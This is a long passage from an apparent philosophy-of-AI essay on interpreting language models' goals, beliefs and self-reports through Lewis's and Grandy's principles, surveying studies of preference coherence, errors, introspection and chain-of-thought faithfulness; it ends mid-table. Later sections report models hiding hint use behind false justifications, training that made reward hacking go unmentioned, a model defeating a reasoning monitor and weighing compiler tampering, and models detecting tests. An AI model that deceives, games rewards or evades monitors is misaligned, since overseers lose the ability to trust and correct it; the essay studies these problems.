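The sign of b is harder to establish. No choices could test it, because reversing the signs of both b and d leaves every prediction the same. Researchers could check the system's internals if they could recognize a representation of reward without relying on the behaviour it causes, but nobody has an independent way to tell what a system's goals are. The best defence of a positive b is Lewis's view that such assumptions are part of what we mean by wanting something. On this view, a state that regularly leads a system away from poems is not a desire for poems.

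That defence covers a system's behaviour as a whole, but b may still be negative for some of its choices. Suppose a route planner misreads some distances in miles as kilometres, and so keeps picking the longer of two roads. An interpreter who insists on a positive b for those choices will conclude that the planner prefers longer roads. The interpreter can test this by giving the planner all distances in kilometres, which should remove the supposed preference.

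We can also test for habits, up to a point. Let h represent the pull of habit, and add it to the rule so that P = 1/(1 + exp(−b·d − h)). A model that is indifferent between code and poems (d = 0) but has a habit of picking whatever comes first (h = 2) will also choose code 88% of the time when code is listed first. If the poem is listed first instead, a model that prefers code will still choose it 88% of the time, while the model with the habit will choose it 12% of the time. But this test can't distinguish a preference for code from a hard-wired habit of picking code wherever it appears.

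### Are models' preferences consistent?

The best-known evidence that language models have coherent preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues' *Utility Engineering* (2025). They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer and required them to answer "A" or "B". The pairs were drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They usually asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, then fitted a utility to every outcome using a noisy-choice rule much like the one above.

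They then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers for three outcomes are cycles, so a model that answered at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. The largest models produced them less than 1% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted new choices better in larger models. Asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

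Some models tended to give the same answer, "A" or "B", whichever order the options came in. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. With $10,000 it always chose the money, and with $1,000 it always chose the car. The case is convincing because the habit appears just where the two options should be close in value. The reading is still charitable, though, and needs a similar check wherever an interpreter relies on it.

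The preferences a model expresses also depend on which answers it is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compares what 24 models endorse in the abstract with what they choose in concrete scenarios. The two agreed better when the models could answer the abstract questions neutrally. But when they could also answer neutrally in the scenarios, many kept answering "depends" or "equal preference", and the agreement fell to zero or became negative. Forcing a model to choose can therefore produce a ranking when it would otherwise decline to give one.

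A model can state a preference without having to act on it. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore made 20 models do the tasks they chose. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, with most of the questions taken from Quora. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences (the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67). In another experiment, the models chose between professional tasks from a range of industries and then started on the one they chose.

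Some models' habit of picking the option in a particular position explains part of this trend. When Wang and colleagues left out the models that strongly favoured one position, the correlation weakened only to −0.60 for questions, but to −0.25 for professional work, which could easily be chance. They prefer the figures for all 20 models because they consider a model whose choices form cycles incoherent whatever the cause. That is reasonable as a description of the choices, but an interpreter trying to identify a model's goals also needs to know whether it is choosing by task or by position.

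They also report that more capable models have stronger preferences, in the sense that their choice probabilities are further from 50%. This measures the product b·d, so more capable models may care more about which task they do, or they may care no more than less capable models but choose more reliably.

### One ranking or several?

Mazeika and colleagues treat the remaining inconsistency as noise around a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption and rejected it. A mixture of rankings can produce choices that noise around a single ranking would not. Suppose a model ranks three jokes in the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and B over C equally often. A model with a single noisy ranking that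 made these choices would also choose A over C at least two-thirds of the time, but this model does so only one-third of the time.

Chawla and colleagues looked for intransitive choices in seven open-weight models. Each model compared every pair within four sets, made up of 50 jokes, 50 people whom a driverless car might have to sacrifice, 50 American cities (which is bigger?) and 50 isotopes (which has the longer half-life?). The researchers presented the pairs in four wordings and both orders. They found more intransitive choices than noise around a single ranking could explain, even within one wording and one order. One model, GPT-OSS 20B, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman before the athlete.

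They conclude that a model contains several coherent points of view and that each answer comes from one of them. A mixture of rankings did often predict the models' choices better than a single ranking. The number of rankings needed varied with the subject. For Gemma 4 31B, one was enough for the driverless car, but the jokes required about three.

The rankings need not be systems of values, however. It takes nearly five rankings to account for OLMo 3 7B's answers about the populations of cities, which are matters of fact. The model was probably guessing in several different ways. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar inconsistency when they asked models how much a given person would pay for various things. No single utility function could reproduce the answers, although the models were judging somebody else's preferences.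 So when a model's choices don't fit one ranking, its beliefs may be the cause.

Human answers about the driverless car took about 2.6 rankings to explain, and GPT-OSS 20B's took 3.9. But the human answers came from a crowd, so some of those rankings presumably belong to different people. This limits the comparison, because we can't tell from these figures how consistent one person would be if they answered every question many times.

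These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. Chawla and colleagues used a more sensitive test, on different questions and mostly on smaller models than the largest ones in the earlier study. A ranking can also predict most of a system's choices even if the rest depart from it systematically. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that nothing in the design of a language model guarantees stable preferences, so researchers have to test for them each time.

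### Systematic and scattered errors

If a system fails in the same way every time, it may be pursuing the wrong goal. If it fails in a different way each time, no single goal is likely to explain the failures. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far models' errors are of each kind. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define the model's error-incoherence as variance divided by total error.

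Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 half the time has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 11 and 15 has an average output of 13, so its squared bias is 9, its variance is 4, and its incoherence is 4/13, or about 0.31.

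Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent than the shorter ones, but about as accurate.

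The effect of size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors became, if anything, more scattered, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Bias and variance were both lower in larger networks, but bias fell faster, so the networks seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

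Hägele and colleagues infer that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this only for tasks like those they tested, where training rewarded roughly what the testers wanted. A study of exam questions can't rule out hidden goals unrelated to exams. They also acknowledge that if training rewarded the wrong thing, bias could come to dominate as models improve.

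Scattered errors also don't show that a model lacks a goal. Under the noisy-choice rule, a model whose only goal is to give the right answer will still pick the wrong one 12% of the time when b is 2 and d is 1. The variance isn't all random either, because in some tests the researchers changed the worked examples in the prompt between attempts. A model that responded to those examples in a perfectly regular way would still have scored as incoherent.

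### Not trying hard enough

A system can want something and still not use all its abilities to get it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this by comparing how well a model does with how well it could have done:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score given its abilities − random score)

For instance, suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Blocks picked at random would give 15 cm on average, and a model with its skill at measuring could reach 18 cm. If its towers average 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gains 2 of the possible 3 cm over random choice. A less skilled model can still score 1 if its towers are as tall as its skill allows.

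Everitt and colleagues tested the parts of a job separately to find out what each model could do. In one test, a model only had to estimate the height of a block, and could use a noisy measuring tool any number of times. In others, it had to measure the blocks and then build something with them. All the models measured less when they also had to build something. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but then took only one.

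Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" made it more goal-directed, but still not fully. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks and on two further tests, one of which was whether they would rebuild a tower after it fell. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait of a model, at least on block-stacking tasks.

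Everitt and colleagues measured only how well models pursue the goal in the prompt, and they acknowledge that training may have given the models other aims, such as keeping answers short. If a model has such an aim, stopping after one measurement may be rational. This is the problem of the planner and the reward again, because the same behaviour could come from a system that pursues the building task half-heartedly or from an efficient one that also aims to keep answers short. To separate them, a tester could make measuring require less text, for example by letting the model take ten measurements with one short command. A system that aims for short answers should then take more measurements, while a half-hearted one might not.

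*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. The agent coped well with changes to its surroundings that didn't alter the task's difficulty, and with goals that required reaching intermediate goals first. But irrelevant cues that resembled goals affected its behaviour.

### From one setting to another

Each of these studies measures a kind of rationality within one type of task. An interpreter usually wants a broader measure, because a goal is supposed to explain what a system does in many situations.

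Zhou and Ackerman (2026) test this directly in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first repeated the method of *Utility Engineering* with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices, so the models' rankings were highly coherent. Then they asked the same models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked highly, and the other used one it had ranked low.

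Working for a highly ranked outcome made no difference to the quality of the work. A panel of language models, which didn't know which version was which, preferred the work done for that outcome 51.2% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The models doing the work could have done better, because the panel preferred the result 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman added a plea to try hard.

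When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the panel preferred the models' work to work done with no sponsor only 40.5% of the time, so the models didn't always ignore the sponsor's offer. This weakens one possible defence of the rankings, that the models didn't expect the sponsor to pay and so would have ignored the offer even if they were perfectly rational. The evidence isn't conclusive, because training to avoid harmful topics might make a model write worse as soon as such a topic appears, whatever it believes about the sponsor.

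Abels and colleagues found that some preferences carry over between tests and games. Three models played three games in which their own earnings, their partner's earnings and the environment could conflict. In one, the players drew on a shared resource that could run out. The models also took 15 tests of these preferences outside the games, ten established and five designed for the study. The researchers instructed the models on what to value, using 24 different sets of priorities.

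A model that gives little to a common fund may not care about its partner, may be planning only one round ahead, or may be discounting what happens later. Abels and colleagues estimated these factors jointly, along with habits and random slips. They also told each model exactly what rule its partner would follow, which removed most of the uncertainty about what the model expected its partner to do. They predicted the models' choices better by allowing for mistakes than by assuming perfect planning. An account fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others, but the preferences the models showed in the 15 tests did not consistently predict how they played.

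Zhou and Ackerman report another mixed result, from Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had little or no reliable effect on how well the models performed tasks.

Capable models seem to meet a standard of near-enough rationality within one kind of task. Their choices are far more orderly than chance, they favour better options, and many of their lapses look like carelessness. This justifies ascribing a goal to a model for the length of a task, especially a goal someone has given it, but not one set of basic desires that governs everything the model does.

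So if a model behaves coherently in one setting, it is worth testing whether its preferences there predict its behavior in another, but the prediction can't be relied on untested. In these studies, preferences carried over best when the model again had to choose between options, as when it moved from one game to another, and worst when the studies measured how hard it worked. Only a handful of experiments support this pattern. For now, someone who has inferred a model's ranking of outcomes from forced choices can predict its next forced choice with some confidence, but can't use the ranking to predict how carefully it will translate a text.

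## Whether models err and describe themselves as people do

An interpreter who finds a model roughly rational at some task still has to explain its errors. Under Grandy's principle of humanity, we should expect the model to err where a person would, and in the same way. Most people who use chatbots also assume that a model's account of itself is sincere and more or less accurate. Experiments bear on both assumptions, but what we can conclude from them about the principle depends on what we count as the same error.

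### What makes two errors the same

Suppose a coat and a scarf cost £110 together, and the coat costs £100 more than the scarf. Many people say the scarf costs £10, but it costs £5 and the coat costs £105. If a language model also outputs £10, its wrong answer is the same as theirs.

In *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023), researchers gave groups of people the same questions they had put to several models. They expected the people to get about 90% right, but many struggled with arithmetic word problems and symbolic reasoning. Their wrong answers were the same as the models' or very similar, even when nothing in the question suggested those answers. The models wrote their answers instead of picking from a list, so coincidence is unlikely.

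The same wrong answer can still have different causes. A model may answer £10 because it subtracts £100 from £110, as people do, or because its training text contains many similar answers to similar puzzles. Changing the numbers helps to separate the two causes. If the coat and scarf cost £130 together, a model that subtracts will answer £30 (the right answer is £15). A model that reproduces an answer from its training text may still answer £10, which hardly any person would.

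We can also ask whether models and people get the same questions wrong. This comparison makes sense only if people's mistakes are fairly stable, because passing lapses of attention have no pattern for a model to share. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that people and models share mechanisms in everyday reasoning. In one of its questions, Ali is facing Chicago and turns right, and participants have to say where Chicago now is. To check whether mistakes were stable, the researchers tested 70 more people and later repeated the questions each person had missed. People's second answers were moderately consistent with their first, though this varied with the type of question. So at least some human errors come from something more lasting than distraction.

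The errors a model makes are less stable than one might expect. *Measured or Real?* (2026) gave 15 models the same 2,365 multiple-choice questions in 32 versions, which differed in wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples in the prompt. It then estimated how reliably a single version shows which questions are hard for a given model. A reliability of 1 means that every version ranks the questions the same way, and 0 means that a single version gives no information about which are hard. Reliability was no higher than 0.65 for any model. Averaging over all 32 versions raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than guessing.

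This limits how much overlap an experiment can find. By a standard result in statistics, if two measurements have reliabilities *r*₁ and *r*₂ and their errors are independent, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

Suppose people and a model find exactly the same questions hard, so that the true correlation is 1. If the reliability is 0.9 for the people and 0.65 for the model, the measured correlation will be only about 0.76. If the model's reliability is 0.85, it will be about 0.87. A researcher who tries each question in one wording could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model's blind spots differ from ours.

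Even if models and people made exactly the same mistakes, the cause would remain unknown, since some questions are hard for anyone. To find the cause, researchers have to intervene. For example, people writing "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" sometimes write "is" instead of "are" because the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner describe tests that compare the probabilities a model gives to the two verbs in sentences like this one. They also describe experiments in which researchers erased information about singular and plural from a model's activations, which made it worse at choosing the verb. Such experiments show what a model relies on, but to say that the model and the writer make the mistake for the same reason, we would also need to know what the writer relies on, and researchers can't do the same experiment on a person.

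### Errors that people also make

People judge arguments partly by whether they believe the conclusion. Many people accept the argument "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly", although the conclusion doesn't follow, since the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. Psychologists call this a content effect because an argument's subject matter changes how people judge its logic.

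Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, tested models and people on three kinds of logic problem. Both did better when the logical answer was believable. The models' confidence was also related to how long people took to respond. This is some evidence that the errors have a similar cause in both, because it is hard to see how a model would learn where people hesitate by copying their mistakes.

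The results were different on one of the three tasks, the Wason selection task. Participants see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". They have to say which cards they would turn over to test the rule. People are notoriously bad at this. The largest models did much better than people, and their mistakes followed a different pattern.

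Human-like errors can also disappear as models improve. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models but disappeared in ChatGPT*, tested models on puzzles like the one about the scarf. Within the GPT-3 generation, larger models gave the tempting wrong answer more often than smaller ones. The early versions of ChatGPT mostly gave the right answer, even when the researchers stopped them from writing out any working. An interpreter who expected human mistakes because GPT-3 made them would have been wrong about its successors within a couple of years.

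*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) reports a different mismatch between models and people when both answer opinion surveys. People gave the same answer to reworded versions of a question about 85% of the time. A model named Scout did so about 90% of the time, and the other eight models always did. Reversing the options on a question about attention to politics lowered the share of people choosing a particular answer by about 4.4 percentage points. The effect was half a point or less for Scout, Qwen and OpenAI's models, but Mistral's share fell by 10.6 points.

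Scout was also more likely than people to repeat its answer when it was asked the same question again, but it more often agreed with opposite statements about its personality. People are usually inconsistent in both ways or in neither, so an interpreter might take a person's steady answers as a sign of settled opinions, but doing the same with Scout would probably be a mistake.

This is compatible with the finding that wording affects which science questions a model gets right. The two studies used different questions and models, and a model can give a stable opinion even when whether it gets a fact right depends on the phrasing. But the findings together don't support a general claim that models are more consistent than people or less consistent.

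### Errors that people don't make

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted where models would fail by considering what training rewards them for. A model that has learned to predict likely text should do worse when the right answer is unlikely text, even on a mechanical task. They tested GPT-4 on a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. The model decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden sentence was likely and 13% when it was unlikely. It was also much better at shifts of 13 places, which are common on the internet, than at other shifts.

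A person who knows the method can shift letters by 12 places about as easily as by 13. They may guess a familiar sentence after decoding half of it, but they could still make progress on an odd one. McCoy and colleagues later found weaker effects in o1, an early model that OpenAI had trained to reason before answering. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its figures are dated, but the researchers' approach still matters here because they predicted the mistakes without imagining themselves in the model's place.

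Current models still fail in stranger ways. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. In another, it sees a neon sign and must give the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in families of four close variants.

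The best five models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single try, and in every family they succeeded at least once in four attempts. But when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants, the average fell to 85.8%. For the weakest of the 18 models, the rate of succeeding at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the rate of succeeding every time.

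Part of that gap is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are random, it will get four tries in a row right only about 89% of the time. So a lower consistency score doesn't by itself show that a model has particular blind spots. It does show that the model had the ability on other attempts, and in this respect its errors resemble those of a person who can count mugs but sometimes miscounts them.

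The models mostly fail at the part of a question that a person with normal sight finds easy, such as seeing which mugs are steaming. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

The exam can't show how common errors unlike people's are, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that produce them. Each original question had to produce a failure in at least one of five models in four attempts. Reviewers also kept it only if the failure would seem absurd in such a capable system, a criterion the paper calls "Shock Value". An equally selective collection of a model's most human mistakes would support the opposite impression. The failures also become outdated quickly. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam in the previous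 six months and invites the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong.

So Humanity works for some of a model's mistakes but not others. The content effects suggest that an interpreter can rely on it where knowledge from human writing competes with logic. It is a poor guide to tasks that require reading an image or producing a kind of text that people rarely write. These boundaries are rough, and the Wason task is an exception to them.

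### When the test is at fault

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a given occasion. A model that miscounts mugs may be unable to count, or it may have misperceived the mugs and counted what it saw correctly. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, argue that researchers often misjudge models by forgetting that this distinction applies to models too.

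A model may fail a test even when it has the ability being tested. Asking it whether a sentence is grammatical, for example, tests both its knowledge of grammar and its ability to give a verdict. Comparing the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is" tests its knowledge of grammar without requiring a verdict. A model may also fail because the test doesn't let it write down intermediate steps it needs, or because a tendency learned elsewhere interferes with a method it has.

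Comparisons with people can be unfair in the same way. Researchers had reported that language models did poorly on sentences with nested clauses, and worse than people. Andrew Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and practice that the models had not. When he put a few examples in the prompt, a large model did as well as the people or better.

The other mistake is to assume that a network lacks a real ability because its method is unlike ours. The network that Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic represents numbers as rotations around a circle and combines them with trigonometry. People don't learn to add this way at school, but if the method works across the whole range of the task, it is odd to deny that the network can add.

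Someone can blame any failure on the test, just as they can make any action rational by inventing a suitable desire. Blaming the test helps only if it points to an obstacle that researchers can remove. If a model miscounts the mugs in a picture because it misreads the picture, it should count them correctly when someone describes the picture in words. If it still gets the number wrong, the problem is with its counting.

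If the model does count correctly from the description, the best interpretation of its original answer is that it reasoned well from a false belief about the picture. Lewis's Charity treats the case of Karl and the town's fast clock in the same way. Humanity does worse here if we imagine ourselves looking at the picture, because we would have seen the steam.

Millière and Rathkopf's argument also raises a problem for Humanity more generally. If we applied Humanity to the network that does clock arithmetic, we would doubt a correct description of how it works, because no person works that way. Grandy could reply that he asked for similar relations among beliefs, desires and the world, not similar methods of calculation. But people's characteristic errors come largely from how they calculate, so without that similarity we lose most of our reason to expect the same errors from a network.

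### How a model says it adds

A person asked to add 36 and 59 and explain how they did it will probably say that they added 6 and 9 to get 15, wrote down the 5 and carried the 1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the same explanation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how the model actually got the answer in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025).

The calculation ran along separate paths at the same time. One estimated the rough size of the sum. Another worked only with the last digits and, in effect, looked up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together these are enough. If the estimate puts the sum somewhere between 88 and 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign that the model carried a 1. (They traced the paths in a more readable stand-in for the network, and checked the main steps by altering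 the activations of the model itself.)

They suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do addition without being shown how. If so, it learned the explanation and the calculation separately, and nothing in training made them match.

It would be wrong to call this a lie, since nothing suggests that the model had anything to gain by hiding how it adds. The model may sincerely believe that it carried the 1 and be mistaken about itself. Lewis's principle of Manifestation, that what someone is disposed to say normally expresses what they believe, would then hold, and the user's mistake would be to also assume that a sincere speaker knows how its own mind works. Or the model may have no belief about its method and produce the text that usually follows such a question. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

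People make this mistake as well. In a study from the 1970s, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and almost all of them denied that position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by giving reasons that would seem plausible for anyone, without observing their own thinking.

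The addition case fits Humanity rather well, since we should expect a creature like us to describe its own thinking fluently but wrongly. Unlike the model, though, a person who says they carried the 1 usually did, because they learned the method and the explanation together at school.

### Whether a model can detect its own states

A model might guess when it describes its thinking and still be able to detect some of its internal states. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by inserting such states into a model. To get a pattern representing the idea of capital letters, for example, he recorded how the model's activations changed when text was in capitals. He then added the pattern to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

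At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected thought about 20% of the time. When Lindsey injected nothing, the model almost never reported one. In the successful cases, it often reported the thought before writing any word connected with it, so it wasn't inferring the thought from its own output.

In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally it apologized and called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activations, it more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The text was the same in both cases, so the model must have been using its earlier internal state.

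These reports do depend on the states they describe, whereas the account of carrying the 1 apparently did not. But with a success rate of 20%, a yes is much stronger evidence than a no. Suppose a researcher injects a thought in half of the trials, and the model reports noticing an injected thought in 20% of the trials with an injection and 1% of those without (the 1% is invented). A yes then raises the probability of an injection from 50% to about 95%, while a no lowers it only to about 45%. A model's denial that it has some goal is similarly weak evidence, even if the model is sincere.

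### Reasoning written before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text looks like a ready-made version of the thought log that Chalmers wants researchers to build. It also has an advantage over an explanation given afterwards, because the written steps become input to the model and can affect the answer. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it gives the considerations that led to the answer.

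Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) recounts an April 2025 test in which Anthropic researchers slipped hints into exam questions. If a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded models for following hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models often left out the hint and wrote a false justification for the answer.

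Leaving out an influence is less serious than inventing a reason. Suppose a hint suggests option C, so the model considers C first, finds an argument for it and stops there. The argument did lead to the answer, although the hint explains why the model looked for it. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can influence the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test of mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures. So the 25% and 39% are probably too low as estimates of how often the reasoning is faithful, though they are fair estimates of how often a reader would learn about the hint.

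Another model often reads this text to check it for misconduct. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of what GPT-6 Astra had done. It failed to flag 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI's documentation doesn't state how many records the comparison used or explain the drop in detection. One natural explanation is that the reasoning made the violations sound justified. The reviewing model may have been too charitable to a system much like itself, though a blind spot shared by both models would have the same effect.

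In other tests, reading the model's reasoning helped to catch problems that were not visible in its actions. The reasoning also seems to respond to the model's situation. In November 2026, OpenAI counted how often six of its models wrote that they suspected they were being tested. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes OpenAI examined from real use of Codex, its coding agent. The suspicion was often right, which would be surprising if the reasoning were unconnected to what the model had picked up about its surroundings.

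### A penalty that fell on the reasoning

Even where written reasoning is informative, training can make it less so. Google gave an example in October 2026, when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model and published two accounts of the safety work behind it, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) and the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut that the developers didn't intend) was meant to apply only to the model's actions, but it accidentally applied to its written reasoning too.

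Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. Over the course of training, words connected with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually indicate reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grading process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change.

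If the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Those the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, and those it did mention fell from about 89 to 80. Someone reading only the reasoning would have seen slightly fewer shortcuts, described in much less incriminating language, and might have concluded that the penalty was working.

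Google's model may fall under Lewis's exception to Manifestation, which covers subjects that have a special reason for deception or secrecy. Perhaps the model came to believe that mentioning a shortcut would lose it points, wanted the points, and so didn't mention it. That would be rational, and an interpreter could in principle have predicted it from the model's goals.

But the training procedure would produce the same silence in a model with no such belief or desire. If attempts lose points for mentioning a shortcut but not for taking it silently, the algorithm weakens the tendency to mention it. The model never has to notice the penalty, expect it or want to avoid it. So training can stop a system's writing from reflecting what it represents without giving the system a reason to conceal anything. Lewis did not need to consider this, because nobody can directly weaken Karl's tendency to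 mention a particular subject.

Google's figures don't show which of these happened. A researcher could test this by telling the model that nobody will read or grade its reasoning. If it had been hiding shortcuts to protect its score and believed the researcher, it should start mentioning them again, while a model that had simply lost the habit would still leave them out. The researcher could also ask the model directly whether it took a shortcut. A model that readily admits to one doesn't seem to have been hiding it.

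An interpreter could defend Lewis's exception by saying that training gave the model a basic desire not to mention shortcuts. That desire would be a reason for secrecy, but it explains too little if the model's silence is the only evidence for it. The explanation would deserve more weight if the model also took other steps to hide its shortcuts, such as deleting a log.

Some models could conceal their reasoning if they had a motive. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, can control what appears in its written reasoning better than any current model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reports that Argon can often defeat a monitor that reads its reasoning, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. He also quotes a passage in which Argon considered tampering with a compiler, the program that translates code into a form a computer can run, and decided against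 it because it would become "a famous example of a deceptive AI". This reasoning is easy to follow, but it also shows that Argon considered how its conduct would look to people, and a model that does this may one day have the special reason that Lewis had in mind.

Silence and false speech also differ under Lewis's principles. Karl can keep to the convention of truthfulness without saying "Ionlay!" every time he sees a lion. Similarly, Manifestation requires Karl's statements to express his beliefs, but it doesn't require him to state every belief. A model that takes a shortcut without mentioning it has therefore broken neither principle. Developers who read a model's reasoning to check on it rely on a stronger assumption, that the model will mention whatever they would want to know. People often don't do this either, and Lewis never assumed that they did. The false justifications in Anthropic's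 experiment are different because the model wrote something untrue.

Training can also make a model more likely to admit what influenced its answer. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, first taught a model to admit when a cue in the prompt had influenced it, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. They then rewarded it for following misleading cues of kinds not used in the first stage. The model learned to follow these cues, but mostly said when it did. Only 6% of its responses exploited a cue without admitting it, compared with 88% for a model that had skipped the first stage. The figure was 99% for a model that had instead been taught to resist the cues before this step.

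The timing seems to matter. The lessons raised the rate at which the model admitted a cue's influence from 8% to 42%, and the later training raised it to 94%, even though that training rewarded the model for using the cues. Google avoids using the output of its reasoning monitors as a training signal, to keep the reasoning informative. Turpin and colleagues' result suggests that reasoning can stay informative even if developers do train its text. It is unclear, though, whether the admissions describe what happened or are only a new habit of speech. A model with only the habit should cite the professor's remark even when it would have answered A without it, and researchers can check this by asking the same question with the remark removed.

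## Whether the principles hide harmful or alien goals

A model's account of its reasoning can leave out goals as well as shortcuts. An auditor who can't rely on that account has to infer the model's goals from its behaviour. The principles of interpretation affect which goals the auditor takes seriously. If they favour decent or familiar goals, an auditor who follows them may conclude that a dangerous system is harmless.

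### Four kinds of goal

A goal can be harmful without being strange, and strange without being harmful. Suppose a coding agent keeps editing files that nobody asked it to change. It might want any of these things for their own sake:

- to help the people who use the files
- to make a rival programmer look incompetent
- to give its own files a prime number of characters
- to give every file in the world a prime number of characters, whatever the owners think

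Both goals about prime numbers are alien, since no person would want either for its own sake. They differ only in scope, so an alien goal that is harmless in a system with access to only a few files may become harmful in a system with access to more.

| Goal | Crude charity | Lewis's Charity | Humanity | Rationalization alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help users (harmless, human-like) | Favours it | Favours it | Allows it | Allows it |
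| Humiliate a rival (harmful, human-like) | Counts against it | Counts against it, but less if the system's history would have warped our values too | Allows it | Allows it |
| Prime lengths for its own files (harmless, alien) | Counts against it | Counts against it | Counts against it | Allows it |
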